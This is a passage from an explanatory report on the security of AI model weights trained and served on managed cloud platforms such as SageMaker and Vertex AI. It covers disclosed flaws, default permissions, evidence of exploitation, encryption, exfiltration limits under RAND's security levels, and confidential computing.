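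From these records, a customer can learn which versions to avoid, whether the provider expects them to do anything and, often, what access an attacker needed. They usually can't find out whether their own project was exposed, how long the flaw existed or how the provider fixed it. The records don't normally include intended defaults, so a company that had dealt with every CVE in the table would still have Vertex AI's broad service agents. It might also have a role that could write to every bucket if it had set up SageMaker before AWS narrowed the roles.

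### How common the exposed settings are

Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* used data from customers' cloud accounts, collected between December 2022 and November 2024. It found that 91% of organisations using SageMaker notebooks had at least one that gave users administrator rights on the machine, which is the default setting. Among organisations using Vertex AI notebooks, 77% had at least one that used Google's default account for virtual machines, which Google had long given broad permissions.

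Orca Security's *2024 State of AI Security Report*, based on accounts the company scanned that year, reports a 98% rate of administrator rights on SageMaker notebooks. It also reports that 45% of SageMaker buckets had predictable default names.

These percentages are easy to misread. Tenable counts an organisation if even one notebook has the setting, so large organisations are very likely to be included. If each notebook had a 10% chance of having some risky setting, an organisation with 20 notebooks would have an 88% chance of at least one:

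*1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88*

The settings also differ from the flaws in the table. Code in a SageMaker notebook can normally get the execution role's credentials without administrator rights, so removing those rights would not stop the thefts described here. Orca's figure for bucket names relates even less directly to the flaws, because it covers buckets that customers already own, while squatting depends on names that are still free.

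Tenable's 77% is the most relevant figure because it concerns what code in a notebook may do with the identity it receives. But it doesn't cover the service agents that run training jobs and AI agents, and neither report measures how many customers have replaced those service agents.

Both companies sell products that find and correct such settings, so they benefit when the problem looks widespread. Their customers are also not a random sample. Companies that pay for a scanner may be more careful than most, or may have bought it because their accounts were badly configured. The figures make it very plausible that most customers keep the defaults, but they are not precise estimates for all users of these platforms.

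### Whether anyone used the flaws

In September 2023, the security company Sysdig described AMBERSQUID, an operation that mined cryptocurrency on several AWS services, including SageMaker. The attackers created SageMaker notebooks whose start-up scripts ran mining software. Sysdig estimated that the operation could cost a victim more than $10,000 a day.

Grzelak later showed that the same feature, start-up scripts, could let someone use a notebook's role. But the miners already had permission to create notebooks and wanted the computing power, so they did not need any of the flaws in the table. Sysdig did not report that they stole models.

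None of the researchers or providers who disclosed the flaws reports that an attacker used them to steal a model. Unit 42 told The Hacker News that it had seen no attacks using the model-upload flaw, and Microsoft knew of none for two of its Azure CVEs. For CVE-2026-8596, one of the SageMaker signing-key flaws, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, entered "none" under exploitation, according to GCVE. CISA made this entry on 15 May 2026, one day after AWS announced the flaw, so it is very weak evidence about what happened later.

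In its bulletins on Vertex AI, Google doesn't say whether anyone exploited the flaws. It sometimes does for other products. In 2025, Google Cloud said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited several flaws in Looker Studio, its tool for making reports and charts. The omission for Vertex AI could mean that Google did not look for exploitation, or that it looked and left out the result.

Lists of AI incidents can make research look like an attack to anyone who reads only the titles. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes research that Unit 42 carried out in a test environment. According to a label on the page, an AI system wrote the entry's summary.

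The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none happened. A victim of cryptocurrency mining gets a large bill, but a company whose model has been copied still has the model and may notice nothing. In the model-upload attack, the thief would have copied the file from a bucket in their own project, so the records of the copying would have belonged to them. In ModeLeak, the copying took place in Google's tenant project. Even in a customer's own account, AWS does not log reads and writes of individual stored files unless the customer turns this on.

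A company that discovered a theft might keep quiet about it, especially if no personal data was involved and the law did not require an announcement.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there was a 20% chance that someone had stolen a model through one of these flaws, and a 10% chance that such a theft would have become public. Given that no theft has become public, the chance that one happened is:

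*(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.18*

The lack of public reports of theft lowers the estimate only from 20% to 18%. If 90% of thefts became public, it would lower the estimate to about 2%. Nobody knows the real figures, but the chance that the copying of a model becomes public is probably much closer to the one assumed for the 18% estimate.

The providers could produce better evidence of whether attackers used the flaws. For the model-upload flaw, Google could search its records for service agents that read models from automatically named staging buckets in an unrelated project. Few customers would have chosen such a bucket on purpose, so the search should produce a short list of possible victims, at least for the period Google's logs cover. Hadad does not mention such a search.

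## What control a lab gives up when the provider runs training

Only Google could make that search, because it holds the records. A company that trains on a managed platform accepts such limits in return for not having to run the machines. How much control it gives up depends on the type of service and a few settings.

### Who trains on managed platforms

Several well-known AI companies train this way. SageMaker HyperPod, AWS's product for large training runs, sets up a cluster of machines that stays in place between jobs. Amazon trained its Nova models there, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod customers*, which also lists Salesforce, Perplexity, Writer, Hugging Face and the video company Luma AI. The page is undated and partly old, since it quotes Emad Mostaque as chief executive of Stability AI, a job he left in 2024.

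*Scaling seismic foundation models on AWS* (AWS News, 2026) reports that TGS, a supplier of geological data, used HyperPod to cut a training run from six months to five days. TGS used 128 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. The games company Roblox has trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on HyperPod, according to an automatically generated account of an AWS talk on DEV Community, a site for programmers.

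AI Singapore trained a 27-billion-parameter language model on managed clusters in Google's Vertex AI, according to *Announcing new capabilities in Vertex AI Training for large-scale training* (Tahilramani, 2025). It released the model openly, as Hugging Face did with models it trained on HyperPod. Because anyone can download these models, the main danger for these labs is tampering before release rather than theft.

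AWS's list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Their absence is weak evidence of how they train, because companies have to agree to appear on a marketing page. These announcements also don't describe how such labs divide the work with the companies whose machines they rent, such as who chooses the software on the machines or holds the encryption keys. Amazon's Nova is the one clear case of a large developer using a managed platform, but Amazon owns the platform, so it gave up no control to an outsider.

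### Job services, managed clusters and rented machines

| | Job service | Managed cluster | Rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | SageMaker training jobs, Vertex AI custom jobs | SageMaker HyperPod, Vertex AI training clusters | Amazon EC2, Google Compute Engine |
| What the customer provides | A container and a request | Jobs, and extra software for the machines | All the software on the virtual machines |
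| Whether the customer can log in | Not by default | Yes | Yes |
| Who replaces a faulty machine | The provider | The provider | The customer, unless it adds another service |

Most of the flaws researchers found in training concern job services, where the customer sees least of the machine. On a managed cluster, the customer's engineers can log in and inspect the machines. Google offers its clusters by invitation only, and the customer sets up the network, storage and permissions, according to Google Cloud's *Get started with training clusters*. For customers who want the most control, Tahilramani recommends renting machines through Compute Engine or Google's Kubernetes service.

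AWS removes login access to the SageMaker training machine when customers fine-tune Amazon's own Nova models. AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* says this is "due to security controls". AWS does not explain further, but the reason is probably that someone who controls the machine could copy the weights. A lab that puts its own weights on a provider's machine faces the same risk from the provider.

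### Identities and machine images

A lab can choose the identity its own code runs under by specifying an execution role on AWS or its own service account on Google Cloud. HyperPod lets a lab give each group of machines a different role, so the machines that prepare data can be denied access to finished weights.

The lab cannot choose the identities that the platform uses for its own work. To create a HyperPod cluster, an administrator needs permission to create a service-linked role, an identity whose permissions AWS defines and customers cannot edit. On Vertex AI, Google decides what its accounts in the tenant project can read.

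Job services let the customer supply a container, but the provider supplies the operating system underneath. HyperPod machines also start from an AWS image. Since August 2025, customers have been able to add their own security tools and other software to that image, according to an AWS article republished as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod enhances ML infrastructure with scalability and customizability* (2025). A lab can therefore inspect and extend the system, but it must still build on AWS's base image.

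HyperPod also runs a start-up script from the customer's storage bucket when it creates a machine. Anyone who can change that script could presumably run code on every new machine, including replacements for broken ones. The lab can prevent this by restricting access to the bucket, but only if its staff know that the script in it runs on the cluster.

Google's training clusters can automatically reinstall a faulty machine's software. This keeps a long training run going, but it might erase evidence of an attack before anyone examines it.

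### Encryption keys

SageMaker encrypts a job's storage by default, using a temporary key for the training volume and the account's default storage key for the output, according to AWS's *Notebook instances, SageMaker AI jobs, and Endpoints*. Customers can instead choose a key they manage through AWS's key service. HyperPod added this option for cluster storage on 27 August 2025, according to AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod now supports customer managed KMS keys for EBS volumes* (2025). Before then, HyperPod used only its own keys for that storage.

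With a customer-managed key, reading the stored weights requires permission to use the key as well as permission to read the bucket. The customer can also disable the key to lock every stored copy at once. However, the training job has to decrypt the weights to work on them, so its role needs permission to use the key, and an attacker who takes over the job gets that permission too.

According to AWS's *Key Management*, AWS always encrypts the operating-system volume of a SageMaker job with a key that AWS manages. Customers also cannot use their own key for the training volume on machines with built-in local storage, where a hardware module encrypts the data. Large GPU machines often have such storage, so this restriction probably affects many of the jobs with the most valuable weights.

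### Network exits

SageMaker training containers can reach the internet by default, though the customer can turn this access off. AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026) warns that malicious code, such as a library installed by accident, could use the access to send data out. The customer must turn on a separate setting to encrypt traffic between machines that train a model together, according to AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job*.

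AWS leaves some of its own traffic unencrypted inside its network, including the commands its central systems exchange with training machines. AWS's *Data protection* says these commands contain no customer data. A customer can't check this or remove the connection, which AWS needs to run the job.

Cutting off a training job's internet access also leaves open the most obvious route for stealing the model. The job has to write its weights somewhere, so the network must allow a transfer as large as the model. On most company networks, an unusually large transfer is a good sign of theft, but here it may just mean that training has finished.

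### Access by the provider's staff

AWS says its staff cannot get into customers' machines. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), by an Amazon engineer, describes a design with no mechanism for anyone to log in to the host computers, read a virtual machine's memory or read its encrypted storage. AWS also makes this promise in its service terms. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and supported AWS's claims. In 2026 AWS added a component that keeps virtual machines isolated from each other, with 330,000 lines of computer-checked proof that it works as specified.

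This is much stronger evidence than a provider's assurance alone. But Wilson describes EC2, the service for renting virtual machines, and doesn't name SageMaker. HyperPod runs on EC2 machines, so the protection against someone reading them from outside should apply there too. A managed service also adds the provider's own programs, which can have flaws. On Azure, strangers could read a machine's logs through a program Microsoft had installed inside it.

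Google's Access Approval and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox let a customer approve certain requests by the provider's staff to see its data. A lab would need to find out whether this covers every copy of the data that its platform makes. The controls apply only to access by people, so a service agent can still read a bucket in its normal work without the customer's approval.

### The timing of fixes

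The provider decides when to repair the parts it hosts, but customers have some of that control on a managed cluster. HyperPod customers can schedule software updates, update one machine at a time and have AWS reverse an update that triggers an alarm.

A lab that takes back control also takes back the work of patching. If it uses custom HyperPod images, it has to watch AWS's list of vulnerabilities and rebuild the images itself. AWS also stops patching older versions of its ready-made containers, according to its guide for the European Sovereign Cloud. A team halfway through an expensive run has a strong reason to put off an update, and it can do so on its own cluster.

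### Where a 140 GB model rests

Suppose a lab fine-tunes all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model with a SageMaker training job. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of the weights takes up:

*70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140 GB*

The job runs on two machines, each of which downloads the whole model. The job saves three checkpoints, which are snapshots that let training resume after a failure. The lab then deploys the trained model on one machine.

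| Where full copies rest | Who owns the storage | Who can read them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input bucket, original weights | The lab | The job's execution role, and anyone else with access to the bucket | 140 GB |
| Two training machines, until the job ends | AWS | Any code in the training containers, and presumably AWS's software on the machines | 280 GB |
| Checkpoint bucket, three snapshots | The lab | The job's execution role, and anyone else with access to the bucket | 420 GB |
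| Output bucket, finished weights | The lab | The roles of the job and the deployed model, and anyone else with access to the bucket | 140 GB |
| Serving machine | AWS | Any code in the serving container, and presumably AWS's software on the machine | 140 GB |

That makes eight full copies, or 1,120 GB. Real checkpoints are often larger because they also store values needed to resume training.

The lab has the most control over the five copies in its own buckets, but it can easily misconfigure access to them. If the buckets have "sagemaker" in their names and the lab uses AWS's ready-made policy, every other role in the account with that policy can read all five. The checkpoints are the easiest to forget because nobody needs them after a successful run, but a late one may be almost as good as the finished model.

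AWS shuts down the training machines when the job ends, so two of the copies last only as long as the run. The lab relies on AWS to delete them properly.

On Vertex AI, every training job in the customer project could read the same five copies by default, because the jobs share a service agent that can read all the buckets. Deploying the model would add a ninth copy, in a tenant-project bucket. In ModeLeak, Unit 42 copied other models' files from such buckets, and Hadad's 2026 model-upload attack also gave access to other deployed models' files. A lab can delete old checkpoints from its own storage, but it cannot set which accounts can read the copy in the tenant project.

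### Whether a lab would do better on its own

A provider can spend far more on security than most of its customers can. Few AI companies could write a machine-checked proof that their virtual machines are properly isolated from one another. A provider can also fix a flaw for every customer at once, as AWS did with SageMaker Canvas. If a thousand companies had each run their own copy of that software, some would still be running the unpatched version today.

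A lab that runs its own cluster can also make new mistakes. A company as large as SAP left internal services without a login, and a start-up that sets up its own cluster in a hurry could easily do the same. A job service at least removes its machines after each run, so an intruder has to find a way in again.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, supports this view for smaller companies. RAND interviewed 32 experts in security and AI, and concluded that small and medium-sized organisations are probably better off relying on large, trusted platforms than building their own protections. It recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger, to resist serious criminals. Two dozen people would be more than half of a 40-person start-up.

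The argument against managed platforms is that a lab can't see or change parts of them. A security team can remove unneeded permissions from its own software, but not from the accounts that Google runs in a tenant project. It also can't read the source code of Microsoft's agent on an Azure compute instance. If the provider considers broad default permissions to be intended, the lab can work around them where a setting exists and otherwise has to accept them.

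Mistakes are also harder to find on machines that customers can't inspect directly. Surana could search the logs of an Azure compute instance, but Unit 42 had to run code on Google's machines to learn how much the prediction account could read. A lab using Vertex AI normally would have had no reason to suspect that the account's access was so broad.

Shared software lets a provider repair its whole fleet at once, but a flaw in that software exposes the whole fleet until the repair. A criminal who breaks into one lab's private cluster gets that lab's models, whereas Wiz's access at SAP could have reached many companies.

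For a start-up whose main threat is ordinary criminals, a managed platform is probably safer, as long as someone replaces the default identities. The case for it weakens as a lab's own security team grows. RAND expects very well-resourced organisations to benefit from adding their own protections, but these are hard to add to a machine the provider configures.

### The standard a lab might need

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

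| Level | Attackers | Some requirements for cloud storage and machines |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Only the most trivial | An ordinary cloud provider's data centre is enough |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, with strong encryption |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious employees | A cloud network reserved for sensitive data; no machines shared with other organisations |
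| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | At least a separate room; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof devices |

A managed platform can help a lab reach the first two of RAND's security levels. It is doubtful that one can meet SL3, which requires that "no third-party service has access to the weights". RAND describes how to store weights with a cloud provider at this level, so it clearly doesn't mean to exclude all of them. But a service agent that can read every bucket is hard to reconcile with the rule. A cluster with dedicated machines and narrow roles would come closer to meeting it.

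SL3 also restricts how people use the weights. One option lets researchers run any code they like, in an environment that sends out very little data. RAND gives an example limit of 400 KB an hour. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the 140 GB model in under two minutes. At RAND's limit it would take:

*140,000,000 KB ÷ 400 KB per hour = 350,000 hours, or about 40 years*

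RAND advises labs to assume that a thief will take a compressed version with four bits per weight, which often works nearly as well as the original. That cuts the model to 35 GB and the theft to about ten years. An adapter gets much less protection. The 168 MB adapter from the ModeLeak example would take 420 hours to steal, or less than three weeks, though the thief would still need the base model.

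Looser limits protect a model of this size poorly. RAND suggests a monthly allowance of 1 GB for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. Together, those accounts could send out the compressed model in about three weeks. RAND was considering models of a terabyte or more, and warns that this approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

Neither a customer-managed key nor SageMaker's internet-free mode limits how much data leaves a job. To set such a limit, a lab would have to put its buckets inside the protected environment and enforce the limit at its edge, which is difficult when the provider designed the environment.

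RAND suspects that the isolation SL4 requires is not feasible with a standard cloud service, but might be with a "more boutique" one. The experts disagreed strongly about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a draft standard for SL5, RAND's highest security level, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it with contributions from security staff at companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, and want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In their design, model weights stay in enclaves on a network with no outside connections. Each enclave is in a single building, runs only code that the lab has tested and signed, and has a physical limit on its outgoing data.

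Today's managed platforms could hardly work this way, because they receive requests over a network and send commands to the machines. A cloud company could still build and maintain such a site for a lab, but that would be closer to a custom construction project than to a product a customer chooses in a console.

Protecting the weights may not be enough, because a training job also contains the lab's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such methods and proposes a separate set of five security levels for them. Someone can pass on an important idea in a short conversation, so limiting outgoing data does little to protect it. A lab that submits its training code to a managed platform has to trust the platform with both its weights and its methods.

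### What confidential computing would restore

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but a computer has to decrypt them before calculating with them. Confidential computing protects them during the calculation. The processor keeps the data in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the provider's host software cannot read.

The customer also needs to know that the right software is running there. Attestation provides this check:

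1. The lab encrypts its weights and tells a key service which software may have the key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software and signs the result.
3. The key service compares the measurement with the lab's list and releases the key only if they match.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

A lab could then verify part of the machine instead of trusting the provider's description of it. The check need not depend on the provider. Lugani and Narjala (2026) report in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers of Google's Confidential Space can have Intel verify the hardware's measurements.

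In ModeLeak, if only approved serving software could have obtained the key, the prediction account could still have copied other models' files, but the attacker could not have read them. Confidential computing protects much less against malicious code that the lab itself brings in. If approved software loads a poisoned pickle file, the program hidden in the file runs inside the protected area with everything else.

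Confidential computing also doesn't fully protect against someone with physical access to the machines. RAND wanted such protection at SL4 but noted in 2024 that confidential GPUs did not offer it. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial products still excluded physical attacks in 2026. They add that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and they want the GPU to control that isolation itself.

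Google's confidential GPU machines are also too small for the 140 GB model. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists two machine types, one with a single 80 GB H100 and the other with a single 96 GB RTX PRO 6000. The compressed 35 GB version would fit on either, so a lab could run it or perhaps train an adapter for it. Full fine-tuning needs several times the memory of the weights alone. A lab could try to split the work over many such machines, but they would have to exchange huge amounts of encrypted data over the network.

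Customers cannot reserve the H100 machine in advance either. They have to use spare capacity that Google can take back, or wait for a machine and use it for at most seven days.

Larger customers can get more control. According to Lugani and Narjala, Google worked with Apple to run Apple's private AI service on Google Cloud, using confidential Blackwell GPUs and host software the two companies developed together. The service answers requests from Apple's users and does not train models, but it resembles the "boutique" arrangement RAND had in mind.

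AWS introduced attestation for rented GPU machines in 2025 and linked it to the release of encryption keys, according to DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatically generated summary of another AWS talk. Google has announced a preview of confidential computing for Vertex AI Workbench notebooks. Neither company's descriptions of these features mention managed training jobs, and Google's instructions for confidential GPUs assume that the customer creates the machine. So a lab that wants this protection during training would probably have to rent the machines and run its own software on them.
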